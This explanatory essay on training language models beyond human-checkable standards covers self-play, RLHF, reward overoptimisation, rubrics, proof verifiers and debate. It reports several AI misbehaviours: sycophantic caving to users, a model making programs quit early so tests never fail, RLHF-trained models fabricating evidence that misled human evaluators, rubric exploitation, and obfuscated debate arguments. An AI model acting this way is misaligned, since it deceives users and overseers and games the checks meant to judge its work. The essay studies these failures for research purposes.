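Whether improvement can continue without limit depends partly on the subject. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and assume that a model that has proved some can learn to prove their neighbours. If the network is well connected and the model chooses new theorems by a suitable random walk, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially. It's unclear how well real mathematics fits these assumptions, and many of the proved theorems may be ones nobody cares about. Chen and Li also propose a way to keep the theorems diverse, to counter the convoluted theorems that appear in practice.

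The best comparison with people comes from AlphaProof. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof can take a hard problem, generate many variants, and train on them before returning to the original, with Lean checking every proof. It reached medal level at the 2024 Olympiad by solving three of the six problems, including the hardest, but the best contestants solve more. AI has made a lot of progress in mathematics since then. The self-play results for *Absolute Zero*, Self-play SWE-RL and the Lean experiment are gains over other models, so they don't establish superhuman performance.

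### When the model also marks the answers

Python and Lean can't check whether a summary is good, so for most language tasks a model that sets its own problems needs another way to check its answers. One possibility is to reward agreement. In 2023, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues at MIT designed the *consensus game*, which Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* describes. In the game, a language model acts as both a *generator*, which answers a question, and a *discriminator*, which judges whether an answer is correct, and the two often disagree.

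A coin toss determines whether the generator should answer correctly or incorrectly. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which was intended. Both get a point if the guess is right. They could score perfectly by both treating Delhi as Barack Obama's birthplace, so they lose points for moving too far from their initial beliefs, much as the human anchor restrained Diplodocus. After about 1,000 rounds per question, they settle close to an equilibrium, and the model gives the answer they agree on.

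Playing the game takes milliseconds and doesn't retrain the model. According to Quanta Magazine, models with 7 to 13 billion parameters became more consistent and answered more questions correctly, sometimes beating models with up to 540 billion. But the game only reconciles information already in the model. If the generator and the discriminator share an error, they can earn points by agreeing on it.

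Training on agreement among a model's own answers carries the same risk. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, a system that sets its own tasks and treats the answer it gives most often as correct. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Another system, SPICE, instead takes both questions and reference answers from documents, which gives it a source of facts outside the model.

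*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a loop in which a model writes both the questions and the answers can't add information, in the technical sense, on its own. A model can still learn without new information. The number 8051 determines its prime factors, for example, but a model that works them out can do something it couldn't do before. AlphaZero learned to play chess from the rules, without any new information about the world. This worked because the rules reliably determined who had won, and a model that marks its own answers has no such check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites research finding that collapse is the default if nothing filters the training data or ties the rewards to reality.

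Researchers have begun to try self-play on open-ended tasks, with a language model as the judge. In *SCOPE* (2026), one copy of a model sets tasks based on documents and another carries them out. A third copy, which never changes, writes a list of criteria for each task and scores the answers. It also screens the tasks, because without this check the first copy began to set generic ones unrelated to the documents. *J-Zero* (2026) rewards one copy of a model for setting tasks on which another scores badly, and penalizes it for repetitive or malformed ones.

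These systems recreate much of what made self-play work in chess: unlimited practice, an automatic score and tasks of suitable difficulty. The score is the weak point because, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes, the judge's competence limits such rewards. If a judge can't tell a good summary from an excellent one, its scores can't train the model to write excellent ones.

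## Can human judgement stand in for the win condition?

No rule determines which of two summaries is better, but a reader can usually say which one she prefers. Preference training uses these choices in place of a win condition. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### From comparisons to a score

Lambert gives the example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer explains that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969". The other says that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. Most adults would pick the second answer for a child, though few could write a formula for what suits a six-year-old. (Lambert notes that AI models now make many of these choices.)

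The reward model learns from such choices to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, which converts a difference in scores into the probability that one answer beats another:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log P over the choices people made. If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher than the other and people chose it, the penalty is 0.31. If they chose the other answer, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

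Reinforcement learning then trains the language model π to score well without moving too far from where it started, by maximising

average of r(x, y) − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that kept Diplodocus close to human play, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

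Training on human feedback can work well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the models' summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). A model that only imitated those references would have had no obvious way to beat them.

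AlphaZero corrects its forecasts against the results of finished games, but there are no such results to correct the reward model's scores, so Karpathy expected optimisation to find bad answers that score well.

### How far can a model push the score?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage done by optimising too hard against a reward model. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judges. They called its ratings the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

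The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the divergence from the starting model. When the researchers simply generated n answers and kept the one that the smaller model scored highest, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants for a given reward model (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, and is back to zero at d = 5. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a d of about 2.4. With reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d × (α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

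The fall in the gold score suggests that the reward model badly overrates certain kinds of answer and that optimisation finds them. Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score would be real, so quality would still improve, only more slowly than the score.

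Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The divergence penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the peak gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that direct methods follow the same curve, using GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in for quality.

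Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, the gain is at most 3.9σ with a million comparisons and only 5.4σ with a billion. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, gains grew with the data as the formula predicts.

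The formula sets no absolute ceiling, but it implies that human votes are an expensive substitute for game results, which AlphaZero produced by the million. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the answers are. Developers could do better by collecting fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers, because people would then see its new mistakes.

### Flattery

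People tend to overrate agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes how Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for their preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

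Preference training doesn't create all of this behaviour, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some before and some after the training that turns them into chatbots. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question, even the models without that training moved towards the claim, and they moved further when it was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source.

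When a user objected to an answer with a message such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the untreated models mostly kept their correct answers. Every chatbot version gave them up more often than the model it came from, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. If the objection named another answer, most chatbots abandoned answers they had been confident in about as readily as ones they had been unsure of, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

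These chatbots had also learned from example conversations, so the result doesn't prove that training on human votes made them give in. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or a combination of the two makes sycophancy worse. The raters' preference for agreement is still a plausible cause, because training a model on their choices would reward it for agreeing.

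### Training that misled the evaluators

A worse possibility is that people can't tell when the training has gone wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing human approval with correctness on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They earned more for correct decisions.

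| Task and training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, with a reward model based on human verdicts on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

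The models barely became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the first setting. In the second, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and better at passing the kind of simple test that people write. One program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

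As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed score caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

But the score was more flawed than the paper reported. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

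Chandna and colleagues re-ran the first setting with complete passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two settings, so their result is also partial. Members of the original team replied, in a response printed with the forum version of the critique, that many developers shorten texts in training, and that the team had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check it.

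The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. It is better evidence about an extreme case in which the judge can't check the facts and the model can't find them, so persuasion is the only way to raise the score. In the corrected version, the model could also raise its score by being right, and that was mostly how it improved.

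### A contest for votes

So far, the model has been trained to maximize a score, but votes can also define a two-player game. Each player submits an answer to the same prompt, and a judge picks one. A player's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer. The two payoffs add up to 100%, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the minimax theorem applies.

Majority votes can form a cycle even when each reader is consistent. Suppose ten readers rank three summaries from best to worst. Two rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by six votes to four, B beats C by six to four, and C beats A by eight to two.

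A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each summary a single score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A has to score higher than C. What the reward model learns instead depends on which pairs people happened to compare:

- If they compared all three pairs equally often, C gets the highest score because it wins 60% of its votes overall. A model that maximises the score will always write C, though most readers prefer B to C.
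- If they compared only A with B and B with C, A gets the highest score. The model will always write A, though eight readers in ten prefer C.

A better solution to the game is to mix the three summaries. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of submitting A, B and C. Compared with an even split, A gains 10 points against B and loses 30 against C, so it breaks even against the mixture when 10b = 30c. B loses 10 points against A and gains 10 against C, so it breaks even when a = c. The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1, or 20% A, 60% B and 20% C.

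| Rival submits | Against A (20%) | Against B (60%) | Against C (20%) | Rival's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 10 + 36 + 4 = 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 8 + 30 + 12 = 50% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16 + 24 + 10 = 50% |

None of the three beats the mixture more than half the time, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models to find this kind of equilibrium. The method replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and predicts how likely a random person is to choose the first. Because the preference model doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent a cycle.

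The language model then practises against an opponent. As in rock-paper-scissors, a model that only learns to beat its latest version may go round in circles. In the researchers' method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. If the blend would write answer y with probability m(y), the next version writes it with probability proportional to

m(y) × exp(η × P(y beats the blend))

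where η sets the size of the step. Answers that do well against the blend become more likely, and the starting model's share in the blend acts as an anchor. In an idealised version, Munos and colleagues prove that the model itself approaches the equilibrium of the game with a divergence penalty. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all past versions, which would be impractical to store for a large language model.

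Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the final judge. One version of Nash-MD beat a model trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. Against the same model, plain self-play won 48.9% of the time, and a model trained only against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. A changing opponent therefore seems to help here too. But no people judged the summaries. The researchers also say the comparison with ordinary preference training isn't a fair test of which is better.

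*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the target of such training a "von Neumann winner", after the mathematician who proved the minimax theorem. Among the related methods that followed, Online IPO approximates the equilibrium by plain self-play, and MTPO extends the approach to conversations with several turns. Theorists are still working on preferences that a single score can't represent, for example in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026).

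Human votes can thus supply the exact payoffs and opposed interests that language tasks seemed to lack. But the equilibrium is optimal only by the voters' standards, and it can amplify their slight biases. Suppose a flattering answer beats an honest one 51% of the time. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium is to flatter every time, because any honest answer slightly lowers the chance of winning.

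An equilibrium strategy protects a poker player from an opponent, and in a contest for votes it protects a writer from rival writers. The reader isn't one of the players, so the theorem doesn't protect her from an answer that wins her vote by misleading her.

### Does the judge set a ceiling?

A model trained on human verdicts may become better than the humans who give them, because comparing answers is easier than writing them, as Karpathy pointed out. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, for example, people recognised model summaries that were better than the ones other people had written. But the best human writers hadn't written those reference summaries, and on news articles the models only came close to the human references.

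Even an unreliable judge can select work well above the usual standard. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, and a judge picks the best of 100. A perfect judge would get a draft 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality does, the chosen draft is still 1.8 standard deviations above average, which puts it in the top 4%. Training can then make drafts of that standard routine, and the process can be repeated from there.

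More judges help only if they make different mistakes. If none of them can tell an excellent legal argument from a good one, they may choose based on traits like confidence or length instead. Human judgement can therefore guide training only up to the best work that judges can still distinguish from slightly worse work, which may be far better than anything they could write. To train a model past the best human writers, developers need judges who would notice the improvement.

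A judge can also choose only among answers that the model produces. Lambert writes that "base models determine the ceiling", meaning that later training has mostly brought out abilities that a model already had. He leaves open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale teaches new ones.

How well judges can tell good work from bad depends on the task and on how much time they have. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people also supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, but they worked in groups of three to five with no time limit, while the evaluators who made mistakes had three minutes each. Jokes are easier to judge, because listeners know almost at once whether they find one funny, and amusing them is much of the joke's purpose. A contract is harder to judge, because a badly drafted clause may look fine to everyone who signs it and cause trouble only years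 later.

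## How far can checkable answers, rubrics and AI judges extend the method?

AI has advanced fastest on tasks where the output can be checked more reliably than by a reader's impression. The table is ordered from the most reliable kind of check to the least.

| What checks the output | Example | Time per check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Code with tests, a proof in Lean | Seconds to about a day | Faults that no test covers, or a valid proof of the wrong statement |
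| Later events | A forecast | Days to years | Lucky guesses |
| An expert's reading | A proof in ordinary prose | Hours to years | Mistakes that the expert misses |
| Readers' taste | A story, a joke, a summary | Seconds to hours | Nothing definite, since readers may disagree without anyone being mistaken |

### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks each one 1 if it's right or 0 if it's wrong. Training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. Suppose a model gets two of eight attempts right. The average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that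 the model can already solve sometimes but not every time.

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and for following a set format, without first giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on the AIME, an American school maths competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. An answer key stays correct however long training lasts, whereas a reward model trained on human votes would have become unreliable under so much optimisation.

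Tests for computer programs are less dependable than answer keys because a test covers only what its author thought of. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model they were training had learned to make programs quit early, so the tests never ran and never failed.

### Does ease of checking decide what AI can learn?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), argued that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By easy to verify, he means that a task has five properties:

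- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks quality closely, with little noise.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can measure any proposed arrangement instantly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, measures them and builds on the best, has improved on known answers to problems like this. A newspaper summary fails the first condition if editors want different things from it. The fourth is then hard to meet too, because it's unclear what quality the check should track.

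Checking isn't always easier than doing. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and that inventing a diet takes a minute but testing it takes years. Checking is especially hard when the writer has something to hide. A contract has to hold up in every dispute that might arise, so its reader must think of all of them, while a dishonest drafter needs to find only one that the reader will overlook. Preparation can make checking easier. For example, an answer key takes work to write, but graders can then use it to mark any number of attempts.

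Karpathy made much the same claim when he called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can learn to do. Calling this relationship a law goes too far, though. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But, as he notes, hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so most solved benchmarks would be verifiable even if verifiability mattered less than he thinks. His claim also doesn't establish how well AI can do on tasks that are hard to verify. He expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

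### Mathematics

Wei's prediction has held up best in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

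Those problems had known answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on open problems, as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result on roughly one in eleven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 63% of the 372 as claimed full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

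How many of these results are right is less clear:

- **Machine-checked proofs.** Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, which would be about 156. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.
- **Known errors.** The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
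- **Expert opinion.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, of which one had a Lean proof.

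People still have to check that a Lean proof addresses the right problem. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim matches the original problem. For example, a file might prove a theorem only about even numbers when the problem concerned all whole numbers. When OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

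Comparing a short statement with a known problem is much easier than reading the whole proof. Five physicists made that comparison for OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists accepted the result in November, without claiming to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof. The result covers half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

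The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof and the statement, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had chosen the approach, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar result, but he credited Claude with the crucial steps and wrote that it "far outpaced me".

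AI therefore looks superhuman at finding proofs for clearly stated problems. No mathematician could settle even a hundred open problems across so many fields, let alone at three hours each. The comparison isn't controlled, because the laboratories chose the problems and the conditions, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. The Riemann proof was also produced by a person and a model together. These are reservations about how often AI succeeds and how much help it needs, but it has still proved things that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

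### Forecasts

We can check a forecast only once the outcome is known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If you believe the chance is 70%, saying so gives you an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

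In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, wrote that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI also took second and fifth place.

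Winning one tournament doesn't prove that an AI forecasts better than the best humans, because luck plays a part and those humans may not have entered or tried their hardest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches. It adds that parity in the July study meant a difference too small to detect statistically. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes AI as equal to or better than the top humans on ordinary questions. But experts thought it was still worse than the best superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI has therefore matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody has yet shown that it is reliably better.

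Waiting for events makes practice slow, so developers use past events instead. They give the system only the information available before the event, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what happened. They can repeat this with different instructions as often as they like, which wouldn't work with human forecasters because people remember the result. The method works only if the model's training text doesn't include the result, since a model trained on text about last year's election can seem to have predicted it.

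### Rubrics as rewards

No later event settles whether a summary is good, but a list of things that a good summary should do can turn one vague verdict into several narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used such lists for training. If cⱼ is 1 when an answer y to a prompt x meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

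r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

Suppose the task is to summarise a newspaper report about a town library. A rubric and one summary's marks might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that the council voted to close the library | 5 | 1 |
| Mentions that a court could still stop the closure | 3 | 1 |
| Gives the closing date | 3 | 0 |
| Has at most three sentences | 1 | 1 |

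The reward is (5 + 3 + 0 + 1) / 12 = 0.75. A program can count the sentences, and a language model judges the other criteria. Gunjal and colleagues point out that training on checkable answers is the special case where the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

Training with rubrics reportedly gave a relative improvement of up to about 30% on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, over training with a single overall score from an AI judge. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, but an AI model grades the answers against them. The gain therefore shows that the trained model's answers met more of the criteria according to an AI grader, not that patients understood the advice or recovered sooner. Rubrics can also help when answers are checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that combined checkable rewards for closed problems with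 rubrics for open-ended ones and did better than with either alone. Other work used rubrics to penalise bad steps in mathematical reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

A model can exploit whatever a rubric leaves out. A summary that gives the three facts about the library in three wooden sentences scores 1, and so does a graceful summary of the same length. If the rubric had no limit on length, the model could include every fact in the article, which might meet more criteria. It can also technically meet a criterion, for example by mentioning the court in a way that misleads readers about the odds. Adding criteria closes gaps that somebody has noticed, as adding test cases does for a program.

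Rubrics also don't settle disagreements about taste. An editor who wants the caveat about the court will give it a weight of 5, and one who wants a quick read will give it 0. The rubric makes their disagreement explicit, but the developer still has to choose between them. The model can then practise by writing thousands of drafts scored with the chosen weights, more than either editor could read.

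### Models that check proofs

A proof in ordinary prose is easier to check than a summary but harder to check than a Lean proof. It is either valid or not, but finding out takes an expert. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI model revises proof claim* that at least five attempts were probably right, but that experts rejected one OpenAI had been confident about.

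*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to automate expert grading of proofs. Rewarding only final answers, as in the AIME, doesn't teach a model to write sound proofs, because a faulty argument can end in the right number. DeepSeek therefore trained a *verifier*, a language model that lists a proof's faults and scores it, to match human experts' scores. A verifier trained only to match scores could correctly give a bad proof a low score but invent the faults it lists, so a second check, *meta-verification*, tests whether those faults are real.

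DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as rewards to train a model that writes proofs. This model also assessed its own proofs and received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for leaving it unreported, so it learned to fix faults before submitting a proof. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, so DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the combined results to train a better verifier without asking experts again.

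DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. The score was unofficial, the model used a great deal of computing, and the human competitors were students. Still, a learned judge helped a model write arguments in prose at a very high level. Because the verifier now supplies much of its own training data, the main danger is a kind of error in proofs that it consistently misses. The proof-writing model would learn to make such errors, and running the verifier again wouldn't reveal them. In mathematics, Lean or an expert can eventually catch them.

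Translation into Lean is making that easier. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. In the same month, a machine checked a number theory proof that the mathematician Harald Helfgott had first announced in 2013 and that had grown to more than 500 pages. Translation can move a task from the third row of the table to the first in this way, but it is hard to see how that could work for a joke.

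### Debate

An AI judge or a hurried person may miss a fault that another AI system could point out. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game based on this idea. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a judge decides which copy gave the more truthful and useful information. A flattering answer can win a simple vote without anyone objecting, but in a debate the opponent has a reason to tell the judge what is wrong with it.

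For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The debater who claims a total must also state the total of each half. If her claim is false, at least one of those totals is wrong too, and her opponent picks a wrong one. She then splits that half the same way. After ten rounds a single number remains, and the judge looks it up. By analogy with complexity theory, Irving and colleagues argued that a judge with limited time could settle much harder questions this way than by examining one side's case, if both sides play perfectly.

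"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea of debate with a judge program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters, each backing a different digit, chose which pixels to reveal. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and most arguments in words contain claims that the judge can't look up.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debates in words in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges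 became more accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that true answers are easier to argue for. But the judges knew almost nothing about the story beforehand, so any honest information about it would have helped.

Later tests found smaller benefits. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones. The judges did better with debates than with a single adviser who might have been told to defend the wrong answer. They also did better than judges answering alone when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play to train a model to win debates. The AI judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate on questions about stories, while training a single adviser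 to persuade the judge brought no such benefit.

A debater can win by exploiting a judge's weakness for confident or lengthy arguments, and the opponent's objections help only if the judge understands them. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Unlike in the example with the numbers, the opponent can't point to the false half, and the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one.

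All these experiments used questions with a correct answer, because the researchers needed one to measure accuracy. A debate about two summaries could still be useful, since one debater might show that the other's summary gives the wrong closing date. But if both summaries are accurate and one is merely duller, no quotation will prove that, and the judge must again decide by taste.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

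Practice on mathematics might also make a model better at explaining and advising, and then the lack of a way to check its answers on those tasks would matter less. Better reasoning should help a model plan an essay or notice a gap in an argument. Telling the Future says its author had doubted that language models could find insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind partly because they began to solve open problems in mathematics. But the companies training these models were also improving them in many other ways, so the models' better forecasts don't show that practice on mathematics was the cause.

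DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it tested its DeepSeek-R1 model after each stage of training. The stage that concentrated on mathematics, programming and similar problems greatly improved the model's reasoning but made little difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. The model's score on that test rose by about 25 percentage points during the last stage, which added rewards based on human preferences. The score reflects an AI judge's preferences, and training for preferences naturally helps on a test of preferences. Still, if skill at mathematics carried over strongly to everyday answers, the earlier stage should have raised the score more.

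The training method also seems to matter. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained the same model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning tended to improve the model in other subjects too, whereas training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. Most of the other tasks also had checkable answers, so this is better evidence about answering questions than about writing.

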